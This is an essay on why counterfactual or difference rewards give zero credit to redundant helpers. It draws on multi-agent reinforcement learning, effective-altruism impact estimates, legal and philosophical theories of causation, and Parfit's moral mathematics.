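# Overdetermined helping and the zero-credit puzzle of counterfactual rewards

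## Two helpers, one need, and no credit

A counterfactual reward gives an agent credit equal to the difference its action made to the outcome. Computer scientists use such rewards to train teams of learning agents, and charities use the same calculation to estimate their impact. The calculation gives an odd result when two agents do the same good deed. Suppose a driver has broken down on a remote road and needs five litres of water to last until a tow truck comes. Two agents, A and B, set out separately, arrive at the same moment, and each pour five litres into her empty can. If either agent had stayed home, she would still have had the five litres she needed, so neither trip made a difference and both agents receive a reward of zero.

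Some definitions make the case exact. A need is something a person lacks, and meeting it has a stated value, here 10. Each agent that helps bears a cost of 2 for the trip. Let G be the value of the outcome, counting only the needs that the agents meet and leaving their own costs out. An agent's counterfactual contribution, which economists also call its marginal contribution, is the value of the outcome with the agent's help minus the value without it:

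D_i = G(all) − G(all without i)

Here i is the agent in question, and "all without i" means that everyone else does what they actually did. A counterfactual reward gives agent i exactly D_i, while a shared reward gives every agent all of G, whatever each did.

When both agents deliver water, G is 10. Without A's delivery, G would still be 10 because B's water would be in the can, so A's contribution is 10 − 10 = 0. B's contribution is 0 for the same reason. The contributions sum to 0 although the outcome is worth 10, and each agent loses 2 by making the trip. If A had made the trip alone, its contribution would have been 10 − 0 = 10, or 8 after subtracting 2 for the trip. B's delivery therefore reduces A's reward from 10 to 0, even though A does the same thing in both cases.

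Help is redundant if other people's actions would have met the need without it. Each delivery is redundant in this sense, because the other would have been enough. The two deliveries together are not redundant, because the driver would have no water if neither helper had delivered any.

### Contributions that sum to too much

A small change to the story produces the opposite failure. Suppose B brings the water in a sealed drum and A brings the only tool that opens it. If either agent is missing, the outcome is worth 0, so each contributes 10 − 0 = 10. Their contributions sum to 20, twice the value of the outcome. Sempere's *Shapley values* gives an example with money, in which Alice and Bob each donate $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Each donor's contribution is 15, so together they can claim 30.

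| Case | G with both | G without A | G without B | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either delivery suffices | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Both agents are necessary | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| Two drivers, one delivery each | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 20 |

The sum matches the total only in the last row. With two agents, and an outcome worth 0 if neither acts, the sum of the contributions exceeds the total by G(both) − G(A alone) − G(B alone), which is what the pair achieves together beyond the sum of what each would achieve alone. This excess is 10 − 0 − 0 = 10 for the sealed drum. It is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 for the two full deliveries, so the contributions sum to 0 even though the outcome is worth 10. The contributions sum to the total when the agents' efforts do not interact.

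Larger groups can give less extreme results. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through three agents who produce 4, 4 and 1 alone. Any two of them together produce a bonus of 3, and all three produce a bonus of 5, so the full team makes 14. If any one agent leaves, the team loses that agent's own output and 2 of the bonus. The contributions are therefore 6, 6 and 3, which sum to 15 because the agents are credited with 6 points of a bonus that is only 5. This over-attribution is general only where agents complement each other, although Garrido-Merchán describes it as the general phenomenon. Where agents duplicate each other, the contributions sum to less than the team's output.

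All of this is consistent, though it can look contradictory. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why with the example of Victoria, who gives $1 million to effective animal charities. She would not have done so without one organisation that introduced her to effective giving and another that told her where to give. Since all three were necessary, each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million, yet together they did not produce $3 million. Each individual figure compares the actual world with one that lacks only that person or organisation, while the joint figure compares it with one that lacks all three. Because these comparisons differ, the individual figures need not add up to the joint figure, and according to the post, the mistake is to add them.

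The same reply covers the two deliveries. A's contribution is 0, B's is 0, and their joint contribution is 10 − 0 = 10. These numbers are consistent, but they don't help someone divide a prize of 10 between A and B. Sempere points out that halving the donors' 15 and 15 would restore the right total, but that no such correction works on zeros. In his example, Leibniz would have invented calculus without Newton, and Newton would have invented it without Leibniz, so each has a contribution of 0. Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the agents could have joined.

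### Overdetermination, preemption and joint necessity

The two deliveries are a case of overdetermination, in which two or more acts are each enough to produce an outcome and all of them take effect. Both agents' water is in the can, and the driver drinks from the mixture. The sealed drum is a case of joint necessity, in which several acts are all required for the outcome.

Preemption is easy to confuse with overdetermination. In preemption, one act brings about an outcome and thereby cuts off another act that would have done so. Suppose A arrives an hour early and fills the can, and B sees that the driver has water and turns back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a standard example in which two assassins take aim at a dictator, one fires, and the other holds fire on seeing her pull the trigger. A preemption case has an asymmetry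 we can appeal to, since A's water reached the driver and B's never did, but in overdetermination the two deliveries differ only in who made them.

A's contribution in the preemption case depends on what we assume B would have done without A. If B still turns back, as B in fact did, the driver gets nothing and A's contribution is 10. If B sees the empty can and delivers, A's contribution is 0. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that the second comparison is correct, because it has the others act as they would have acted without A, and that the first is an error. Sempere applies the same reasoning to hiring. If seven qualified people apply for a post worth 100, any one applicant's contribution is 0, since another would have taken the job. The choice of comparison makes no difference when A and B deliver simultaneously, because B delivers under either assumption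 and A's contribution is 0.

### Why pay for the difference at all

The obvious alternative is a shared reward, and the trouble with it is easiest to see by adding a third agent, C, who stays at home. Under a shared reward all three receive 10. A and B keep 8 after the cost of the trip, and C keeps the full 10. Under a counterfactual reward C receives 10 − 10 = 0, because removing an agent who did nothing changes nothing. (The shared reward also fails to add up, incidentally. It hands out 30 for an outcome worth 10. In training software this hardly matters, since the reward is a number in a learning algorithm and nobody has to fund it.)

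Agents that learn by trial and error face a further problem. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) notes that the same shared reward follows a useful action, a redundant one and one with no effect. An agent that sees only the team's score therefore has little evidence about which of its actions were useful.

This problem led to the formula. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center studied large systems of many learning agents with little or no central control. They took as given a "world utility", the G of the formula, and looked for private rewards that would lead each agent to raise it. They proposed rewarding each agent with G minus the value of G when that agent's part in events is set to zero. They named this reward the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank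 Capra film, because it resembles how the world would change if the agent had never existed. Later researchers call it the difference reward.

D_i has two advantages as a reward. First, the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so if i switches to an action that raises D_i by 3, G also rises by 3, and the agent cannot improve its own reward at the system's expense. A shared reward also has this property, so *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) notes that a designer needs another reason to choose between the two. Wolpert and Tumer's reason is the second advantage, that an agent can learn more easily from D_i. They imagine a typical resident of Peoria, Illinois, whose reward is the output of the whole American economy. Other people cause almost all the changes in that figure, so he cannot tell how his own actions affect it. Subtracting the value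 of the economy without him removes most of the noise.

Unlike the comparison that the forum post defends, Wolpert and Tumer's version sets the agent's part to zero without working out how the rest of the system would then have developed. They count this as a strength, because the calculation needs no model of how the others react. But the imagined world may be one that could never have come about.

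Designers who use the formula today often want it to give zero. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train pairs of language models in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit starts from the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the difference is 0. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a shared reward would have reinforced a Thinker that made no difference. That seems right for their set-up, where the two models cannot each lose credit because of the other. Without the Solver there is no answer, so they calculate no matching difference for it. In Moghaddasi's firefighting simulation, both agents can lose credit, because an agent earns nothing for a step in which it treats the same cells in the same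 way as a teammate. Two agents that wet the same burning cell therefore both get zero, even though at least one of them had to wet it.

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited time and money, use the same subtraction when they talk about impact. Sempere writes it as the value of the world minus the value of the world without the agent. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to revive an injured person and damages the person's spine. The bystander has apparently saved a life, but the paramedics would have revived the person without the injury, so the bystander's contribution is the spinal damage. The resulting advice is to look for neglected work that nobody else was about to do.

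In real cases, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the agent, and these estimates are unreliable. In August 2026, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, announced a study of 22 organisations that steer donors towards effective charities. Most of them rely on short surveys to find out what donors would have given anyway. Even among organisations with roughly similar types of survey, about 60 per cent of the apparent difference between their figures came from differences in method rather than in their donors. In the story of the two deliveries, each helper still gets zero credit even though everyone can agree on every number.

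### Cause, credit and incentive

The zeros are puzzling partly because people read the same number as an answer to several questions. One is the practical question of what reward will make agents act well, and the test is how agents behave when rewarded this way. If B knows that A is already on the road with enough water, a reward of 0 for a second delivery gives B good reason to stay home and save its 2, and the driver loses nothing. A reward can pass this test even if it isn't a fair judgment of anyone.

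Who deserves credit is a separate question. A and B each gave up 2 to help a stranger, and it would be strange to thank either of them less because the other turned up, which neither could control. 80,000 Hours sets the question aside because, in its view, what matters is that more good gets done, whoever does it. That is a reasonable rule for choosing a career, but it doesn't help decide whom to thank. Blame raises the same problem. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release the language model GPT-2, where the first release already does all the damage, so each person's counterfactual contribution to the harm is 0. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) examines a rule that blames each agent for the improvement it could have made on its own, with the others' conduct fixed. The rule can blame a group for more than the group could have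 put right, and can assign very little blame where agents had to coordinate. If the agent with the drum and the agent with the tool both stay at home, the rule blames neither, because neither could have saved the driver alone.

The remaining question is who caused the benefit. This question is the closest to what the formula measures, because an influential tradition in philosophy explains causes as things that make a difference. The subtraction therefore looks like a test for causation that also measures how much benefit was caused. Many people who use the measure infer causation from it without comment. Rethink Priorities considers a donor who, without any advice, would still have made an equally large gift to a charity just as good. It writes in its announcement that the organisation advising this donor "didn't cause that impact". By the same inference, neither A nor B caused the driver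 to have water, although she would have had none if both had stayed at home.

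## Whether a redundant helper causes the benefit

The step from "she would have had water anyway" to "A did not cause her to have water" relies on the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes it as the standard test in law. Each delivery fails the test because the other agent's water would have been enough, although the two deliveries taken together pass. So by this test, neither A nor B caused the driver's relief.

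The but-for test makes the same comparison as the counterfactual contribution but gives a yes or no instead of a number. When a single need is either met or unmet, an agent passes the test exactly when its contribution is 10 and fails when it is 0. If the test were a complete account of causation, a reward of zero would prove that the agent had not caused the benefit.

Preemption shows that the account is incomplete, because an act can fail the but-for test and still be a cause. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's. By the but-for test, Suzy did not break the bottle, but she plainly did.

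Overdetermination is harder because people's judgments about it are less firm. In *Causation as Influence*, the philosopher David Lewis (2000) held that when two candidates are exactly on a par, it may be unclear whether to call each of them a cause or neither, but we can still call the combination a cause. He added that we can't call one a cause and deny it of the other. In an earlier postscript to his paper *Causation*, Lewis (1986) suggested that when common sense gives no clear answer, we should find the theory that does best on the clear cases and accept what it implies about the unclear ones. Several repaired versions of the but-for test are candidates for that theory, and most of them imply that A and B both helped cause the driver's relief.

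### A slightly different relief

One repair is to define the outcome more narrowly. Lewis calls an event fragile to the extent that it could not have happened at a different time or in a different manner. With both deliveries, the driver's can holds ten litres of mixed water. Without A, it would have held five litres, all from B. If her relief is so fragile that this change would have made it a different event, then the relief that actually occurred depended on A's delivery, and equally on B's. Neither delivery is then redundant, and A and B are joint causes, like the agents with the drum and the tool.

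Lewis considered this proposal in 1986 and rejected its extreme form. In his example, eight soldiers in a firing squad shoot and a ninth, gentle soldier does not. If the small difference between seven bullets and eight makes a different death, so does the difference between eight and nine. The gentle soldier would then have caused the death by not shooting, as much as each of the others caused it by shooting. Similarly, in the roadside case, C stayed at home, and if C had come too, the can would have held fifteen litres instead of ten. A standard strict enough to make A's delivery a cause of that particular relief also makes C's absence a cause of it.

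Lewis's other example involves no redundancy. A man, Boddie, eats a large dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison and slightly changes the time and manner of his death, but nobody would ordinarily say the dinner killed him. To count A and B as causes but not C or the dinner, we would need a strict standard in some cases, a lenient one in others, and a rule for choosing between them. Lewis thought the work of finding this rule was "not so much unfinished as unbegun".

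Under Lewis's 2000 proposal, an act is a cause if, without it, the outcome would not have occurred, or would have occurred at a different time or in a different manner. This avoids the question of when one event becomes a different event. It still counts many trivial influences as causes, since even a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock. Lewis replies that we may ignore negligible differences, as we do when we call a dusty box empty. When a real cause also makes only a tiny difference, he compares the sizes of the differences. Suzy's throw makes more difference to the shattering than Billy's does, but if Billy's made roughly as much, he would be a joint cause. A and B each supplied five of the ten litres, so by this comparison they are joint causes.

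Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, applies Lewis's idea to two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot would be enough to kill. It is indeterminate which shooter is causally responsible if we ignore the minute differences between the possible deaths, but both are if we count those differences and they are equal. Either way, a shooter can't conclude from "he would have died anyway" that his shot was not a cause. In another of Petersson's cases, two bullets strike a mechanism that drops a weight on the victim. Either bullet alone would release the weight, and the death would be identical in every detail. He argues that if each bullet is enough and each actually operates, each shooter caused the death. Fragility can't explain that verdict, because removing either one of the shots would leave the death unchanged.

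Schaffer argues in *Causation, influence, and effluence* that Lewis's revised account gives neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for causation, and that it leaves out physical connection. If physical connection is what matters, both deliveries have it, since the driver drinks water from each. Whichever account is right, small differences in her relief would not change the rewards, because the outcome is worth 10 if she has the five litres she needs, however the water is mixed.

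### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Another repair, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from legal theory, leaves the outcome as it was. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that is enough for the outcome, and the set would not be enough without the act. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the test to a largely identical one by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and to the work of J. L. Mackie, which the legal scholar Richard Wright built on in 1985.

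The driver's intact, empty can and A's pouring five litres into it form a set of conditions sufficient for her to have the water she needs. The set does not include B's delivery, although that delivery also happened. Without A's pouring, only the empty can remains, so A's act is a necessary element of the set and therefore a cause. By the same argument, B's delivery is a cause too. C's staying at home is not a cause, because no sufficient set needs it. The test also gives the right answer for the sealed drum, where every sufficient set must contain both the drum and the tool.

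Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, writes that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly do so once they learn of it, though he is describing the reception of his own work. He also separates causation from legal responsibility and liability, so a court that finds that A and B both caused something must still decide what each of them owes, if anything.

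The difficulty is that Billy's accurate throw, together with the intact bottle in front of him, also seems "sufficient" for the bottle to shatter. Lewis raises this problem for any analysis that defines a cause as a member of a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the effect by the laws of nature. A defender of NESS has to require more, perhaps that the conditions in the set produced the outcome through a completed process. Billy's throw fails this requirement because his rock never struck the bottle. A's and B's deliveries meet it because the water from both reached the can.

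### Testing one helper with the other removed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more formal repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. They describe a situation with variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. Let A be 1 if the first agent delivers and 0 if it does not, let B be the same for the second agent, and let W be 1 if the driver has the water she needs. For the two deliveries, W = max(A, B), so one delivery is enough. For the drum and the tool, W = min(A, B), so both agents must deliver. Halpern uses the same two equations for a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match.

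In Halpern and Pearl's original version, we may change the other variables before applying the but-for test. To test A, we set B to 0, meaning that B stays at home. The driver then has water only if A delivers, so A's delivery is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's. A second clause stops this from making everything a cause. With the act in place and the other variables changed, the outcome must still occur whichever intermediate steps we hold at their actual values. Billy's throw fails this clause because his rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole.

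Halpern's modified version of 2015 is stricter, letting us hold other variables only at their actual values. B delivered, so B stays at 1, and the driver has water whatever A does. A's delivery alone is no longer a cause. Setting both deliveries to 0 does leave her without water, so the pair is the cause, and each delivery is "part of a cause". In the drum case, each agent's act is a cause by itself because it passes the plain but-for test. Halpern sees some advantage in a definition that separates the two cases, and he notes that what we call causes in everyday language are often parts of causes in his modified sense. He also proves that any part of a cause under the new version is a cause under the two older ones. Much of the disagreement about A is therefore over which label to use.

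The label's dependence on the variables in the model matters more. Suppose we add one variable for water that comes from A alone, one for water from B alone and one for water from both. The water came from both, so "from B alone" has the value 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove A's delivery, the equations leave the driver with no water, so A's delivery becomes a full cause even in the modified version. B's does too, by the matching argument. But if we add only the variable for "from B alone", A's delivery is a cause and B's is not even part of one. Halpern defends this result by arguing that the choice of variables shows what we want to know about. But it is a poor way to judge helpers, because it treats A and B differently when nothing in the story distinguishes them, which Lewis said we could not do.

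Under some stricter definitions, neither helper would be a cause. One is by the philosopher Ned Hall, and Halpern's counterexample to it has the same structure as the can case. Two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and a machine counts the total. To show that the first vote matters, we have to remove the second, but that changes the count from 2 to 1, and Hall's definition requires every step between cause and effect to keep its actual value. Likewise, removing one helper would leave five litres in the can instead of ten. Halpern replies that this requirement is too strict, since it should be enough that the final outcome stays the same.

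A harder objection is the case in which an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival. But the victim survives if either the assassin refrains or the bodyguard acts, and both happened, so the equation is the same as for the two deliveries. The original definition makes the bodyguard's act a cause, and the modified one makes it part of a cause. Equations alone can't distinguish the bodyguard from A, and Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations.

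His remedy is to ask how normal the imagined world is. The antidote matters only in a world where the assassin uses poison, and that world counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. This test still seems to count A and B as causes. Their deliveries matter when compared with a world where neither of them comes, and on a remote road that is at least as normal as two strangers arriving at once with water.

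Halpern also considers unequal contributions. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 120 kilograms were needed to kill them, each company is a cause under every version of the definition. If 50 were enough, the case is like the two deliveries. If it took 80, only A is a cause under the modified definition, but B is also a cause under the older versions if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern does not think the right answer is clear. He notes that in law, one typically wants to count B as a contributor, and suggests that a graded measure of responsibility or blame may handle the case better.

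### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, supply such a measure, based on the original definition. An act that is not a cause of the outcome has degree of responsibility 0. For any act that is a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. For the two deliveries, A becomes decisive as soon as we remove B, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. B's is also 1/2. If n helpers each bring enough water, we must remove the other n − 1 before any one of them is decisive, and each has degree 1/n. The agents with the drum and the tool are decisive already, so k is 0 and each has degree 1.

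| Test or measure | Two deliveries, either enough | Drum and tool, both needed | C, who stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause | Not a cause |
| Extremely fragile events | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Also a cause |
| NESS test | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, original | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Not a cause |
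| Halpern–Pearl, modified | Each is part of a cause | Each is a cause | Not a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each | 0 |
| Counterfactual contribution | 0 each | 10 each | 0 |

The degrees for the two deliveries sum to 1, and multiplying them by 10 gives each agent 5, the same equal split as the Shapley value. But Chockler and Halpern's formula measures how close an act came to being decisive, not how to divide a prize, so the degrees need not sum to 1. The degrees for the drum and the tool sum to 2. If the driver needs ten litres and three agents bring five each, any one of them becomes decisive once we remove one other, so each has degree 1/2 and the sum is 3/2. Chockler and Halpern's own example is an election with eleven voters. When the winner takes all eleven votes, five others must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. When the vote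 is 6–5, each of the six majority voters has degree 1.

A low degree of responsibility is not a criticism of an act either. Chockler and Halpern point out that no component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility, because a system that depends heavily on one part fails when that part fails.

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average of an agent's degrees of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. If each thinks he is equally likely to be that one, each has degree of blame 1/10, although the degree of responsibility is 1 for the man with the live bullets and 0 for the rest. The same calculation works for a benefit. If A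 thinks B is as likely to come as not, and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if B comes and 1 if B doesn't, A's expected degree is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that neither measure accounts for intentions or for what else the agent could have done, and both seem necessary for a moral judgment.

### How people judge members of a group

Psychologists have compared this measure with laypeople's judgments. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado used a game in which each member of a group counted triangles and a rule combined their answers into a group result. They studied how knowing the rule affected the responsibility that participants gave each player, and compared three models. Under the simple counterfactual model, which is the but-for test, a player is responsible only if a change in that player's answer alone would have changed the group's result. The matching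 model bases responsibility on how far the player's count was from the true number of triangles, regardless of the group's result. The third model, Chockler and Halpern's, predicted participants' judgments more accurately than either of the others, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research on explanation.

The models' predictions differ most clearly in cases like the two deliveries. When two players have each done enough for the group to win, the simple counterfactual model assigns no responsibility to either, while Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns 1/2 to each. The triangle game therefore counts against the idea that people simply apply the but-for test, although the model that best predicts judgments overall can still be wrong about some cases.

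Later experiments suggest that the degree of responsibility is also too simple. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) built team tasks in which some members were complements, who both had to succeed for the pair to contribute, and others were substitutes, only one of whom had to succeed. In three experiments, participants blamed a player more for the team's loss when a complement had succeeded than when a substitute had. This makes sense if they were asking how the player could have made a difference, because the pair still needed the player's success after a complement succeeded, but not after a substitute did.

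Zultan and colleagues also found that judgments depended on how many ways a player could have become decisive. Chockler and Halpern's formula uses only the shortest way, so two players with the same k get the same degree of responsibility even if one had many more ways to become decisive. Further work adds a player's perceived importance before anyone has acted, which neither the formula nor the but-for test includes.

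These experiments on complements and substitutes measured blame for losing, whereas A and B met the need. But the two situations have the same logical structure. If the agents with the drum and the tool both stay at home, either absence is enough to leave the driver without water, so her thirst is overdetermined, as her relief was, and each agent has degree of responsibility 1/2. People might still treat credit and blame differently for other reasons, so the results on blame are only indirect evidence about how they would credit two successful helpers.

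What would have happened otherwise does affect people's causal judgments. In the experiments on physical events that Gerstenberg reports in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, participants judged pairs of cases very differently when the actual events were identical and only the alternatives differed. When there were several candidate causes, their judgments were sensitive to more than one aspect of causation. People therefore seem to use counterfactuals when they judge causes, but they don't rely only on the single comparison in the but-for test.

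### Being a cause without making a difference

These cases require Petersson's distinction between being causally responsible for an outcome and making a marginal contribution to it. An act is causally responsible, in his purely descriptive sense, if it is part of what produced the outcome, and it makes a marginal contribution if it makes a difference to whether the outcome occurs. He argues that an act can be causally responsible without making a marginal contribution, and he uses an act's tendency to cause harm to explain how it could be wrong even when it makes no difference.

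Lewis's doubt remains, since someone may still prefer to say that only the combination of A and B caused the driver's relief. That combination still includes what A and B did and nothing that C did. Yet all three agents receive a counterfactual reward of zero, so someone who sees only the rewards cannot tell which of them drove out with water.

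## Whether help can count because of what people do together

Although neither delivery made a difference by itself, the two together made a difference of 10. Perhaps each counts morally because it belongs to that pair. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for this idea in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but withdrew it four years later in an unpublished draft.

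Parfit accepted that redundant help makes no difference. He rejected the view that each member of a group produces an equal share of what the group achieves, and proposed instead that an act benefits people only if they end up better off than they would have been had the agent acted differently. Suppose a rescuer can save either J's life or K's arm. If the rescuer doesn't save J, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save K's arm. In ordinary speech, a rescuer who saves J gives the greater benefit. Parfit replied that for moral purposes this rescuer gives J no benefit, and should save the arm. That is clearly the right choice, since J then keeps his life and K keeps his arm. By the same test, neither A nor B benefits the driver.

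### Two shooters and one victim

The second of the five mistakes Parfit identifies is to assume that, in judging whether an act is right or wrong, "the only relevant effects are the effects of this particular act". He tests this assumption with Case One, in which X and Y shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter leaves the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, so by Parfit's measure neither harms him. If only the effects of the particular act matter, neither shooter acts wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd.

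One response would be to give up the measure and say that each shooter harms the victim after all. Parfit kept the measure but claimed that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Similarly, he claimed that a person sometimes ought to do something that benefits no one by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together benefit people. Philosophers call these ideas plural harm and plural benefit. In the road case, they let us say that A and B together benefit the driver, although neither does individually.

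Case Two involves preemption. X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Each would have killed him even if the other had not acted. Neither act leaves him worse off overall, since the few minutes of life he loses because of Y matter less than the pain he avoids. But he would have lived if both had acted differently, so Parfit concludes that together they harm him and that each acts wrongly.

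In Case Three, X poisons the victim as before, but Y can now save another person's life in a way that will, as a side effect, kill the victim at once and without pain. Y does this because the victim is about to die anyway, and Parfit thinks Y is right to do it. Yet here too the victim would have lived if both X and Y had acted differently, which seems to imply that Y again acts wrongly.

Parfit answers that by the same reasoning Fred Astaire would be guilty too, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. The group who together harm or benefit someone is therefore the smallest group that would have prevented the harm or benefit if all its members had acted differently. In Case Three this "group" is X alone, because Y would have done nothing if X had not used the poison. In Case Two the outcome would have changed only if both X and Y had acted differently,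 so the group includes both of them but not Astaire.

The rule works well for the two deliveries. The driver goes without water only if both A and B stay home, so they form the smallest group, which excludes C for the same reason it excludes Astaire.

### Five people on a platform

Parfit's own counterexample to the rule is the Third Rescue Mission. A hundred miners will live if four people stand on a platform, and five people stand on it. None of the five makes a difference, because the other four would have been enough. Parfit says that the five together save the miners, but the smallest-group rule does not give this answer. The miners would die if any two people stepped off, so each of the ten possible pairs meets the rule's condition. Parfit acknowledged that there is no single smallest group here and that his rule needs a further claim.

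The problem extends beyond this case. If an outcome needs k of the n people who act, preventing it takes n − k + 1 of them acting differently. That number equals n only when k is 1, so the rule identifies the whole group only when any one member would have been enough. It therefore works for two or ten helpers who each bring five litres, but not for the agents with the drum and the tool, because either could have left the driver without water by staying home. The rule treats each of them as a smallest group of one, even though they clearly benefited the driver together.

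Later in the chapter, Parfit gives another example of redundancy. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert. A thousand altruists have each poured a pint into a water-cart, which will be driven out to the men so that they can share the water equally. The cart holds exactly a thousand pints, so it is already full when you arrive with another. You have no reason to pour yours in, because a pint would overflow.

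Once you have poured, each of the others' pints was as unnecessary as yours, because if any one of the thousand had held back, your pint would have filled the gap. So even if their pints reached the men and yours was wasted, that doesn't set you apart from them. Parfit concludes that by pouring you would join the group who together benefit the wounded men, and that membership alone can't give you a reason to pour.

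He suggests that the difference between you and the earlier altruists is what each of you had reason to believe. They did not expect you, but you can see that the cart is full. He adds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that they believe is too large, or would be too large if they joined. A group is too large if one or more of its members could have failed to act without reducing the benefit. A and B form too large a group by this definition, because one of them could have stayed home. So even in 1984, Parfit's appeal to groups gave a helper no reason to bring water she knew was redundant.

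### Whether this is a mistake at all

The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that the second "mistake" is a truism. Parfit's wording concerns an act that is right or wrong because of *its* effects, and in Petersson's account, Jackson thought an act's effects could only be the effects of that particular act. Ben Eggleston agreed with him about the wording. Both treated "its" as a slip, although Petersson notes that Parfit repeated it in several places.

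Jackson also argued that once the slip is corrected, consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are, ought to accept the supposed mistake. One of his arguments compares Case Two, where Y spares the victim some pain, with Case Three, where Y saves someone else's life. A consequentialist shouldn't care who receives a benefit, so if Y acts rightly in one case, it is hard to see why Y acts wrongly in the other. Petersson replies that Y gives the victim no net benefit in Case Two, but Parfit says that the pain avoided outweighs the minutes lost, which suggests a small one. Eggleston has a better reply, which is that Y acts in Case Three only because X has used the poison, whereas in Case Two Y would have killed the victim in any event.

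A more serious argument concerns who does the killing. If X holds fire in Case One, Y kills the victim alone, and if X shoots, they kill him jointly. The victim dies either way, and consequentialists do not normally care who causes a death. Eggleston answers by distinguishing what makes an outcome better from what makes conduct better. In his example, someone must either kill one of your parents or let you kill both. Killing the one is better conduct, so it can matter who does the killing. Petersson points out that this does not meet the objection, since killing the one is better only because fewer people die. When X shoots alongside Y, the number of deaths stays the same.

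Jackson's remaining argument is that Parfit would have to excuse a shooter whose bullet arrived just too late to be even part of the cause, so guilt would depend on which bullet reached the heart first. Petersson correctly replies that Parfit's rule would not excuse this shooter. The victim survives only if both shooters hold fire, whichever bullet arrives first, so both belong to the group.

Jackson's arguments don't show that a consequentialist contradicts himself by judging an act as part of a set. Eggleston thinks Jackson begged the question by assuming otherwise, and Petersson is inclined to agree. But the point about who does the killing shows that such a consequentialist has to criticise X for an act that left the world no worse, or praise A for a trip that left the driver no better off.

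### Joining in, and what an act tends to do

Eggleston defended Parfit against Jackson, but he thought the defence contradicted Parfit's rejection of equal shares. If A's delivery matters because it is one of a set, then mere participation matters, whatever the delivery causes. An equal share gives someone a reason to join a rescue that would succeed without her, and Eggleston thought Parfit rejected equal shares for exactly this reason.

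Petersson sees no contradiction, because Parfit can deny that joining is worth a full share of the lives saved and still accept that it is worth something. This makes Parfit's view consistent, but it implies that joining has some value even when nobody needs your help, and most people would want that value explained.

Petersson's main answer is that Parfit need not appeal to participation, because an act can be causally connected with an outcome without making a difference to it. In Case One, each shot starts a process that will kill the victim unless the other shot, or both jointly, does so first. Petersson calls this a causal tendency. He means a tendency in the single case, like that of ice starting to give way under a reckless skater, rather than a general tendency of shots to kill people. Both shots have this tendency, but nothing Astaire does has it. On this account, X's act is wrong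 because of the tendency that made it a member of the set, and its membership adds nothing to the wrongness.

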